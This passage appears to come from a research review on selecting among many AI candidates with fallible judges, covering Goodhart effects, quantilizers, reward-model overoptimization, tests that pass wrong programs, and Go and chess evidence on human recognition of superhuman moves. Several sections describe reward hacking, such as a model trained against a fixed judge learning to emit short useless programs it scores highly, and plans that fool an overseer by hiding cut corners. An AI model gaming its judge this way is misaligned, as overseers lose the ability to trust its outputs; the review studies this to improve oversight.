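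$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad \text{where } d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

Here $d$ is 3, so the formula gives 90. The actual crossover is at about 440 plans of each kind. The formula's figure is too low because it uses the same approximation to $M_n$ that overstated the loss from a weak judge.

### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse what happens as the search for high scores intensifies without limit. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how often the error takes extreme values. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers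 have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

If a judge's errors are light-tailed enough and independent of quality, an extremely high score probably reflects both high quality and an error in the candidate's favor. Expected quality then rises without limit as the required score rises, provided that quality itself has no limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has much lighter tails, an extremely high score is almost entirely due to error. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, as the required score rises, the expected quality of the candidates above it falls back to the average of all candidates, so the gain from searching disappears.

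They sampled scores from two models trained to predict human ratings and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but their results for light-tailed errors also assume that error is independent of quality, which they think is probably false in practice. If the clinic plans with the most impressive savings save money by cutting corners that the manager can't see, the manager overrates worse plans more, and the winner can be worse than an average plan.

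Christiano's agent rates actions on a scale from 0 to 1. Bounding scores rules out this kind of collapse, because the manager can no longer overrate a plan by 55 standard deviations. However, an absurd plan and an excellent one can now tie at the top of the scale. Iyengar shows that as $n$ grows, the success rate of choosing the highest-scoring candidate approaches the precision among candidates in the top band of scores. With bounded scores, the precision ceiling therefore applies again, and it could be low if excellent plans are rare.

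### Searching less

The most obvious remedy is to consider fewer candidates, which limits the average hidden damage. A candidate can only win if the system draws it, so best-of-$n$ selection makes any particular candidate at most $n$ times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw. If a random plan does hidden damage of $k$ on average, the winner therefore does at most $nk$ on average, whether or not the manager knows what the damage is.

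Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same fact to work out how far to search. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the judge's average squared error on random candidates. The winner's average squared error is then at most $n\varepsilon^2$, so its average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Let $C$ measure how rarely the system produces the quality of answer we hope to match, so that $C = 10$ if one draw in ten is that good. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall from that standard is at most about

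$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The left-hand term is the risk of never drawing a good answer, and the right-hand term is the risk of choosing a bad one. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total is 0.20 for 100 candidates, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000, where the guarantee is worthless. The total is lowest at about 160 candidates. This is a worst case, and in the normal model results can keep improving far beyond that number. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

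The right number of answers to sample differs from one question to the next, so it is hard to know in practice when to stop. Yano and colleagues suggest estimating the number from the scores themselves. Their method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher one consists of good answers, and stops sampling if the formula for $n^*$ indicates that further sampling would start to favor bad answers. It doesn't require anyone to label answers as right or wrong, but it will mislead if the higher curve consists of convincing mistakes.

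### Choosing at random among high scorers

An alternative is to search widely but not always choose the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks those actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, explains that picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as acting on the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. This is because no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Best-of-n selection has the same property with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so its limit rises with the number of candidates, while a quantilizer's limit stays fixed.

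In the example with misplaced decimal points, picking at random from the top 1% of plans gives an expected quality of 2.43, which beats every entry in the table. Flawed plans are 0.1% of the total, so they make up a tenth of the top 1%, and the rest are excellent. Picking from the top 10% gives 1.74, and picking from the top 0.1% gives zero because that group contains only flawed plans. The method therefore works only if the manager has some idea of how common serious errors are. It also loses some quality when errors are harmless. With normal errors and $r = 0.5$, picking from the top 1% gives 1.33, compared with 1.93 for the best of ten thousand.

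Taylor proved that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if hidden costs can be unlimited, hidden benefits can't, and the average hidden cost of the base distribution is known. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the best strategy changes under other assumptions. If hidden costs are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either choosing the highest-scoring option or imitating the base distribution. If both are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. In Carey's experiments with three simple games, quantilizers outperformed agents that maximised a flawed score, but they clearly outperformed imitation in only one game.

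The discussion below *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another difficulty. Suppose a school hires at random from among the teachers whose pupils get the best test results. This works if a limited number of teachers inflate their results, but that limit may disappear once teachers learn the rule and adapt to it. Likewise, an agent whose plans come from a model trained on the manager's approval no longer draws from a harmless base distribution, because training has already made plans that fool the manager more common. Repeated decisions also weaken the protection, since two choices in a row from the top 10% can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely.

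Developers more often discourage a model from straying too far from its original behaviour by penalising a measure called KL divergence. This gives weaker protection than a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence and no improvement in quality. It can do this by occasionally producing an enormously overrated answer and otherwise behaving as before. A quantilizer can't, because it limits how much more common each answer becomes.

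### Penalising uncertain scores

The manager could also say how sure she is. Suppose she gives each plan a rating $\rho(a)$ and a margin of error $u(a)$, and that the true value $v(a)$ always lies within that margin. The agent chooses the plan $\hat a$ with the highest cautious rating, $\rho(a) - u(a)$. Then for every plan $a$ on the list,

$$v(\hat a) \ge \rho(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \ge \rho(a) - u(a) \ge v(a) - 2u(a).$$

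The agent's choice is therefore at most $2u(a)$ worse than the best plan $a$, where $u(a)$ is the overseer's uncertainty about $a$. If the agent ignores her uncertainty, the bound depends on her largest error on any plan. When the agent subtracts her uncertainty, a plan she rates at 31 minutes, give or take 15, scores 16 and loses to one she rates at 24, give or take 3, which scores 21. An absurd plan can do no harm as long as she realises she can't judge it. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves, in a model with normally distributed quality, that the right penalty for uncertainty does strictly better than best-of-n selection.

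Huang and colleagues propose a method that treats scores as less trustworthy the further the agent moves from its usual answers, and it doesn't need the judge to report any uncertainty. It picks among the answers that score above a threshold, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds it, so it resembles a quantilizer that favours higher scores. With the right threshold, the shortfall is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and they prove that no method can guarantee a substantially smaller one. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is about 0.03, compared with roughly 0.1 for best-of-n selection with the ideal number of candidates, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Considering more candidates never weakens the guarantee, but setting the threshold correctly requires knowing how accurate the judge is.

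### Checking a shortlist carefully

These remedies leave the judge unchanged. If a more accurate check exists but takes too much work to apply to every option, the agent can use the original judge to draw up a shortlist for it. In the rare-option example, a judge with a false acceptance rate of 1% would pass about 110 of ten thousand plans. If the manager then studied each of those and wrongly accepted only one bad plan in a hundred, independently of the first judgement, the combined false acceptance rate would be 0.01% and the ceiling would rise from 9% to 91%.

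*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) studies how much quick screening can add when careful checks are scarce. If screening scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the benefit grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates screened. Much larger gains require a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few candidates score far above the rest and their high scores reflect real promise. The calculation for the clinic also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But a plan that looks good on a quick reading because it never mentions urgent patients may look just as good to a manager who spends a whole day on it.

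## What happened when models searched harder against fallible judges

To tell whether wider search helps, researchers need to know the true quality of what the judge selects. Asking people would take too many ratings, so most experiments treat a larger AI model or a more thorough set of tests as the truth and use something weaker as the judge.

### Reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the person, and smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its choices and served as judges. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote candidate answers, and the judge picked the one it scored highest. As the number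 of candidates grew, the chosen answer's score from the judge kept rising, but its score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell.

The decline followed a simple formula. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gain in true quality over a single random answer was close to

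$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. But $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, so if 100 candidates gave the best result, the formula implies that the gain would disappear only at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

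Training the language model on the judge's scores, instead of using them to select among the model's answers, produced a similar rise and fall. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original version had about the same effect as stopping training early. Judges trained on more comparisons led to better results, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

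Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, the gain is roughly proportional to

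$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}.$$

This explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, considering more candidates doesn't help unless the judge also learns from more comparisons. Since $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, making good use of ten times as many candidates takes at least about ten times as many comparisons. The gain also grows so slowly with data that, ignoring constants, doubling it means raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

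The theory behind the rule assumes that a judge has no information about answers that weren't in its comparisons. Real judges can generalise, so this assumption is too pessimistic, but the rule still fits the trained judges well.

### More attempts find more right answers

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of problems for which language models produce at least one right answer in many attempts. This coverage kept growing as the number of attempts rose by a factor of 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The 56% figure assumes a judge that recognises a correct solution whenever there is one.

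Each further gain in coverage takes many more attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts tends to fall in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, usually with $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. The paper also proves that it is better to try each unsolved problem once in turn than to keep working on one until it is solved, since a few hard problems can use up most of the budget.

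Iyengar used the answers that Brown and colleagues had released to compare coverage with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage was 98%, meaning at least one attempt was correct on that share of the problems, but majority voting was right on only about 43%.

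Voting fails whenever some wrong answer is more common than the right one. The model was right on 27% of its attempts on average, so if every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have found a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. On problems like these, the right answer may appear only a few times among thousands of wrong ones, and adding votes makes a wrong answer more likely to win. Some of the 98% is probably luck, since 10,000 attempts can produce a short numerical answer by chance.

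### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Programming tests are usually better judges than a vote, but they miss some errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write solutions to short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP until one passed the original tests for each problem. They then ran the accepted programs through much more extensive tests, which they used as the standard for correctness. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

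Stroebl and colleagues found that precision, which sets the ceiling on accuracy, was lower for weaker models. In many cases, a weaker model's precision was below the accuracy of a stronger model's first attempt, so the weaker model could never match that accuracy however many programs it wrote.

Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often. On HumanEval, the share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results have different denominators, so they can both be true. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program and accept wrong ones at the rates Iyengar found.

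| Out of 1,000 attempts | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 88% | 97% |

The strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable. The weak model reaches at most 88%, which is below the 90% the strong model achieves on its first attempt without tests.

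A judge's record with one model can therefore mislead us about the next. Iyengar found the same problem in 16 of 19 reward models that judged answers to 500 MATH problems (MATH-500). With a fixed passing score, these 16 passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the passing score separately for the larger and smaller models so that 90% of each one's correct answers passed. This adjustment is possible with judges that give scores, but not with a fixed set of tests.

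### When to stop trying

A wrong program that passes the tests can do more harm than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct accepted program a value of 1, a wrong accepted program a cost of $c$, and no accepted program a value of 0. If a share $\pi$ of accepted programs is correct, accepting one is worth

$$\pi - c(1-\pi),$$

which is positive only when $\pi > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 4$, at least 80% of accepted programs must be correct. At that cost, for all four models in one comparison, it was best to stop after at most five attempts, even if further attempts were free. At high enough costs it was best not to try at all.

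More attempts hurt because answers accepted only after many attempts come mostly from hard problems and are more often wrong. The rate of wrong acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

*Mining or Synthesis?* tested the same effect in mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and an automatic judge accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

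| When the model first produced an accepted response | Accepted responses that the mathematicians rejected |
|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

With samples of this size, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. The mathematicians also rejected right answers whose reasoning was unsound, so the share of wrong final answers was lower than these figures. Two AI judges noticed fewer of the problems and put the figure for the last group at 24% and 13%.

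These errors matter when developers use the accepted answers for training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 20.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on answers selected from 16 attempts per problem. It averaged 21.7% after training on answers selected from two attempts per problem, even with only a third as many examples.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar's eight AI judges accepted, on average, about half of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500. A third of the answers fooled at least six judges. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 15% would have fooled that many.

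Repeated judging lowers precision when it raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer by a larger factor than the chance of accepting a correct one. To see how often this happens, Iyengar compared one judgement with a majority of nine on MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, drawing a judge at random for each judgement.

| Effect of using nine judgements | MATH-500 | GPQA |
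|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Up by 5% | Down by 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Up by 3% | Up by 7% |
| Share of problems on which precision fell | 61% | Not reported (it rose on 86%) |
| Average precision with unlimited candidates | Unchanged at 72% | Up from 57% to 64% |
| Success rate with 64 candidates | Almost unchanged | Up by 4.8 points |

The eight extra judgements helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, so we can infer little about how reliable a verdict is from the number of judges.

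Combining different models also helps search less than one might hope. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct tended to fail on the same MATH problems, and each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Using both added 1.6 points to the success rate, compared with the five points it would have added if their failures had been unrelated.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that estimates the accuracy of many reward models and AI judges and combines their outputs into a single score, giving some judges more weight than others. In Iyengar's analysis of their data, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score from between 4 and 64 candidates was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, while choosing among the answers that AI judges accepted was right on about 81%. So weak judges can be much more useful together than a simple vote suggests.

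On GPQA, however, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct only about 43% of the time, while answers accepted on a single judgement were correct 46% to 49% of the time. A score can be informative over most of its range and still rank convincing mistakes at the top.

### Collapse in a small domain, a plateau in a larger one

Reddy and Karmakar tested judges on artificial programming tasks, where running a program reveals its true score. Their weak judge estimated the score without running the program, using features such as its length and which instructions it contained. They tested this judge first in a domain with about 46,000 possible programs and then in one with about ten billion, where they also tried a stronger judge that used 359 features.

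| Domain | Judge | True score as search widened |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak | Peaked near 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048 |
| Small | Running the program | Rose throughout, to 0.83 at 2,048 |
| Larger | Weak | Peaked at 0.191 with 256 candidates, then levelled off at 0.184 by 4,096 |
| Larger | Strong | Rose throughout, from 0.06 to 0.36 at 4,096 |

In the small domain, the weak judge's choice from 2,048 programs was hardly better than a random program, which scored 0.08. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted that the same would happen in the larger domain, but it didn't. The stronger judge might still fail with a wider search than they tried.

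The simple formula, in which a judge with correlation $r$ obtains a share $r$ of a perfect judge's gain, also failed. In the larger domain, the weak judge's scores correlated at about 0.50 with the truth, but with 4,096 candidates it obtained only 32% of a perfect judge's gain. The formula overestimated the gain on 76% of the tasks. It assumes that errors are random noise, but this judge consistently overrated certain kinds of program, and a wider search found more of them. For AI judges of ordinary code, the formula greatly underestimated the gain. The version based on ranks predicted those judges' results with a typical error of four percentage points, but it was off by about 14 points in the larger artificial domain.

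Reddy and Karmakar had two Claude models judge programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 without running them. On 60 MBPP problems, Haiku as judge obtained 84% of a perfect judge's result when choosing from 2 programs and 73% when choosing from 32. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 86% to 82%, a decline small enough to be chance. The researchers found more programs that the judges badly overrated by searching through Haiku's honest attempts than by asking a model to write misleading ones.

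Training against a judge did far more damage than selecting with one. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on MBPP for 400 steps with four sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Judge's score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Judge updated with an AI model's ratings | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Judge updated with test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
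| Test results only | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the fixed judge, the true score reached 0.62 and then collapsed as the model learned to write very short, useless programs that the judge scored highly. Updating the judge every 25 steps, using results from 10% of the model's recent attempts, prevented most of the damage. These are single runs with a deliberately simple judge, so the exact figures mean little. But the runs support using some outcome feedback to correct a judge's errors, even when checking every candidate is impractical.

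### Frontier models as judges

A capable judge can also make a method look better at selecting than it is. If the judge can answer the question itself, it may just pick whichever candidate matches its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving by also asking each judge to answer without seeing any candidates.

Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions eight times each. The questions were about videos in the Video-Holmes benchmark, and other models watched the videos and chose among its answers.

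| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer from Qwen3.5-27B | 55.6% |
| Majority vote of eight answers | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol choosing among the eight | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol answering without the candidates | 54.1% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 78.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, did better with the candidates than either model did alone. An overseer hopes for this kind of margin from an approval-directed agent. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 3.1 points above the vote, and none of four weaker judges clearly beat the vote. The weakest, Phi-3.5-V, scored 7.1 points below it. The best judge's advantage on this benchmark was also no longer statistically secure after the researchers stopped crediting correct answers that weren't among the candidates.

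Doubling the number of answers to 16 raised coverage to 82.5%, while the vote stayed at 59.0%. But coverage is a generous standard here, because the questions have six options and eight random guesses would include the right one 77% of the time. Much of the gap between 62.0% and 78.8% may therefore come from lucky guesses that nobody could identify without solving the problem.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On TempCompass, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by almost eight points, but it did about a point better when it answered without the candidates, so its advantage there came from being a better solver. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the vote. *Selecting or Solving?* found no sign that judges help more when the gap between the vote and coverage is larger.

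### Testing whether a judge holds up

To test how a judge copes with wider search, Reddy and Karmakar propose measuring the true value of the judge's choice as a share of what a perfect judge would have obtained from the same candidates:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[v(\text{judge's choice from } n)]}{\mathbb{E}[v(\text{perfect judge's choice from } n)]}.$$

A judge remains reliable if this share stays high as $n$ grows. But wider search can still be worthwhile when the share falls. For the stronger judge in the larger programming domain, the share fell from 94% to 59% while the true score of its choices rose sixfold. A test should therefore report both the share and the true score. A falling true score is a reason to search less, while a falling share shows how much a better judge would add.

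The candidates also need to come from the model that will be used, and the problems need to be hard enough that the candidates differ in quality. Reddy and Karmakar had to leave out half of the MBPP problems and 89% of the HumanEval problems because all the candidates were equally good, so a judge could not pick a worse one. They also hoped the judge's average error on checked candidates would warn of trouble during training, but it was almost unrelated to how much the judge was overrating the model's programs at the time.

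Showing that a judge rarely accepts bad candidates takes many test cases. If it rejects all of $m$ bad candidates, we can be 95% confident only that its false acceptance rate is below about $3/m$. When one candidate in a thousand is good, 90% success requires a false acceptance rate of at most one in 9,000. Confirming that rate would take about 27,000 candidates known to be bad, and the judge would have to reject them all.

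Reddy and Karmakar have published a prediction that other researchers could test with fewer resources. On problems that a judge could solve on its own 30% to 70% of the time, they expect its share of the perfect result to fall by at least ten percentage points as the number of candidates rises from 2 to 256. The prediction would be wrong if a leading model's share fell by less than five points. Their own tests of AI judges stopped at 32 candidates.

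## Whether people recognise good options they would not have found

Most of these experiments used a program or another model as the judge, but the optimistic view requires people to rate an excellent option highly even when they would never have thought of it. Board games offer the clearest test, because programs now play chess and Go far better than any person and can estimate how good a move is independently of human judgement.

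### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, which presses down on an opposing stone from diagonally above. It played the stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which by conventional thinking let Lee take too much territory along the side. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

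Accounts of the first reactions differ. According to *MONA*, the move looked like a blunder and baffled top players. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started that day, someone reports second-hand that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at a move, apparently this one. But Google Arts & Culture quotes a more admiring reaction from the match, "I think we're seeing an original move", and according to RealKM, a knowledge management website, the move's cleverness was immediately apparent. Lee walked out of the room, came back and played his reply.

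After Lee lost, opinion moved in AlphaGo's favour. Lee said he had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). One forum user suggested that Gu Li and the others might have to reconsider. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, later called the move "so beautiful".

The win is a poor reason to change one's mind about move 37, since a program can win despite a mistake. Analysis of the game gave better evidence. Kierulf explained in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), published on the day of the game, that move 37 made sense of a strange exchange AlphaGo had started at move 15, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. The Go program KataGo later analysed the game and would have made one other exchange before playing the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo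 vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 is the estimated chance of a player finding the move, not the share of professionals who would have approved of it if they had seen it. Google gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee found during play and which won him the game.

Farquhar and colleagues are probably right that approval alone would have been unlikely to produce move 37, at least if the overseer is a professional judging moves at a glance. Even if she found the move interesting and playable, the agent would play a conventional move if she thought it was slightly better.

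However, the game's commentators had only minutes to react, while the overseer in Christiano's design has hours and could ask AlphaGo how it expected the game to continue. Kierulf worked out part of the explanation within a day. Move 37 is therefore better evidence about first impressions than about considered approval. It is also a single move, and it became famous partly because AlphaGo won.

### At sight, after explanation, after a trial, or in hindsight

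People can recognise a good option at several points, and approval can use some of them more easily than others.

| When the overseer recognises the option | What she has seen | Whether approval can use it |
|---|---|---|
| At sight | The option itself | Yes |
| After explanation | Reasons for it, or how it is likely to continue | Yes, but a good explanation can also sell her a bad option |
| After a trial | Results from a simulation or a small, reversible test | Yes, if she first approves the trial |
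| Only in hindsight | What happened after the agent acted | Not for that decision, but she may judge the next one better |

A MONA overseer can ask for an explanation or commission research before she rates an action, so she has several chances to change her mind about an option that looks bad at first. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain itself can make cheating within a single step more likely.

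An option that people recognise as good only in hindsight is harder to judge in advance, because it can look just like a bad one. *MONA* points out that a strategy nobody understands may be a real discovery, or it may be a bad strategy that scores well because the agent has reached a situation the scoring rule doesn't fit. In Go, the rules determine who won, so the scoring rule is never wrong. The clinic manager has no such rule, so she can't assume that a plan she finds baffling will turn out to be good, as move 37 did.

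### What professionals learned from stronger programs

Hindsight about one option can help people recognise the next one at sight. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for this in about 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move the player made, $w_{\text{human}}$, and after the move KataGo preferred, $w_{\text{AI}}$. With both in per cent, the quality of the decision is

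$$100 - (w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}}).$$

A Go move that lowers the chance of winning by three percentage points scores 97. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017.

Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by how early a move created a sequence that nobody had played before in their database. After 2016, players began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves improved more than their other moves. The table compares average move quality, in percentage points, with that of ordinary moves before superhuman programs appeared, adjusting for differences between players and between stages of the game.

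| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move in each game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points more when they departed from known play than on an ordinary move, and now lose only about 0.1 points more. Only one of up to 60 moves per game counts as new, so these moves directly account for about 3% of the total improvement. Most of the improvement came from better play in general.

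Shin and colleagues checked whether some of the improvement could have come from memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the moves KataGo recommended, so they had evidently learned ideas they could apply in new positions.

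This favours the optimistic view, because it means professionals could understand many of the improvements they had missed. But it doesn't show that they would have recognised those moves without help. A Go program estimates the chance of winning after each move, so players could check their own judgement against it. The programs had also learned by winning games, with nobody rating their moves. If they had instead been trained on the approval of professionals in 2015, players might have learned much less from them.

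Professional Go players saw the result of every game they played, yet their openings barely improved in 66 years. This is also some evidence against the view that people only need to see results. Each result depends on many moves by two players, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. The database holds roughly 100,000 games, while AlphaGo had played tens of millions against itself.

The quality of professionals' first ten moves seems to have risen slightly during the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues raise the possibility that players discovered stronger openings without fully appreciating them. If so, these players failed to recognise good options even after trying them in real games, and gave them up.

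A judge who has seen many strange moves turn out well also has less reason to reject the next one, even when it is a mistake. In a collection of comments from Google DeepMind (2017), the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that since AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". Fan had to assure readers of *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that one move AlphaGo played against itself was not a misprint. Go players can use a program to check whether a strange move is a mistake.

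### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people recognise good options after an explanation, using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to particular kinds of plan, and kept those that were missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on these plans, studied the lines of play AlphaZero had calculated, and attempted a new set of puzzles.

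Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. The percentages Schut and colleagues report are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| Second | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| Third | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
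| Fourth | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first test and 24 of 52 in the second. Everyone improved, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. No group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test.

While thinking aloud, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. They had found the move and judged it to be worse, so an agent would have gained nothing by only showing it to them. This supports Wentworth's view that people often need the same skill to recognise good options as to find them. Seeing how the game would continue seems to be what helped the grandmasters.

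The second test was harder than recognising a move after an explanation, because the players had to apply an idea to a new position. They may therefore have appreciated more of AlphaZero's moves than their scores suggest. But they knew that the lines came from a much stronger player, so they could have raised their scores by guessing which moves AlphaZero would choose, without understanding why those moves were good. And because Schut and colleagues kept only the ideas that another AI system could learn, we can't infer from their results how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could understand.

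Other research raises the possibility that many of these options would be hard to explain. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This is only indirect evidence about whether people can recognise good moves, because a person may see that a move is good without thinking about it the way the network does.

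### An experiment with club players

Grandmasters are the best human judges of chess. Many overseers would be much further behind their agents, so an experiment with ordinary club players would be closer to the problem. Each player would first choose a move in a position where a strong program knows a better one. The player would then rate three moves without knowing where they came from: their own, the program's, and a tempting mistake. Separate groups would rate the moves under different conditions:

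- At sight, players would see the three moves and nothing else.
- After explanation, they would also see a likely continuation and the best case for each move, including the mistake.
- After a trial, they would see the results of many quick games that programs had played from each of the three positions.
- In hindsight, they would play one of the moves in a game of their own and rate it once the game was over.

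Another group should get extra time to think but no new moves, to check whether thinking longer is enough to find the better move. The mistakes should come from a search for moves that club players overrate, because an agent's search would find such moves.

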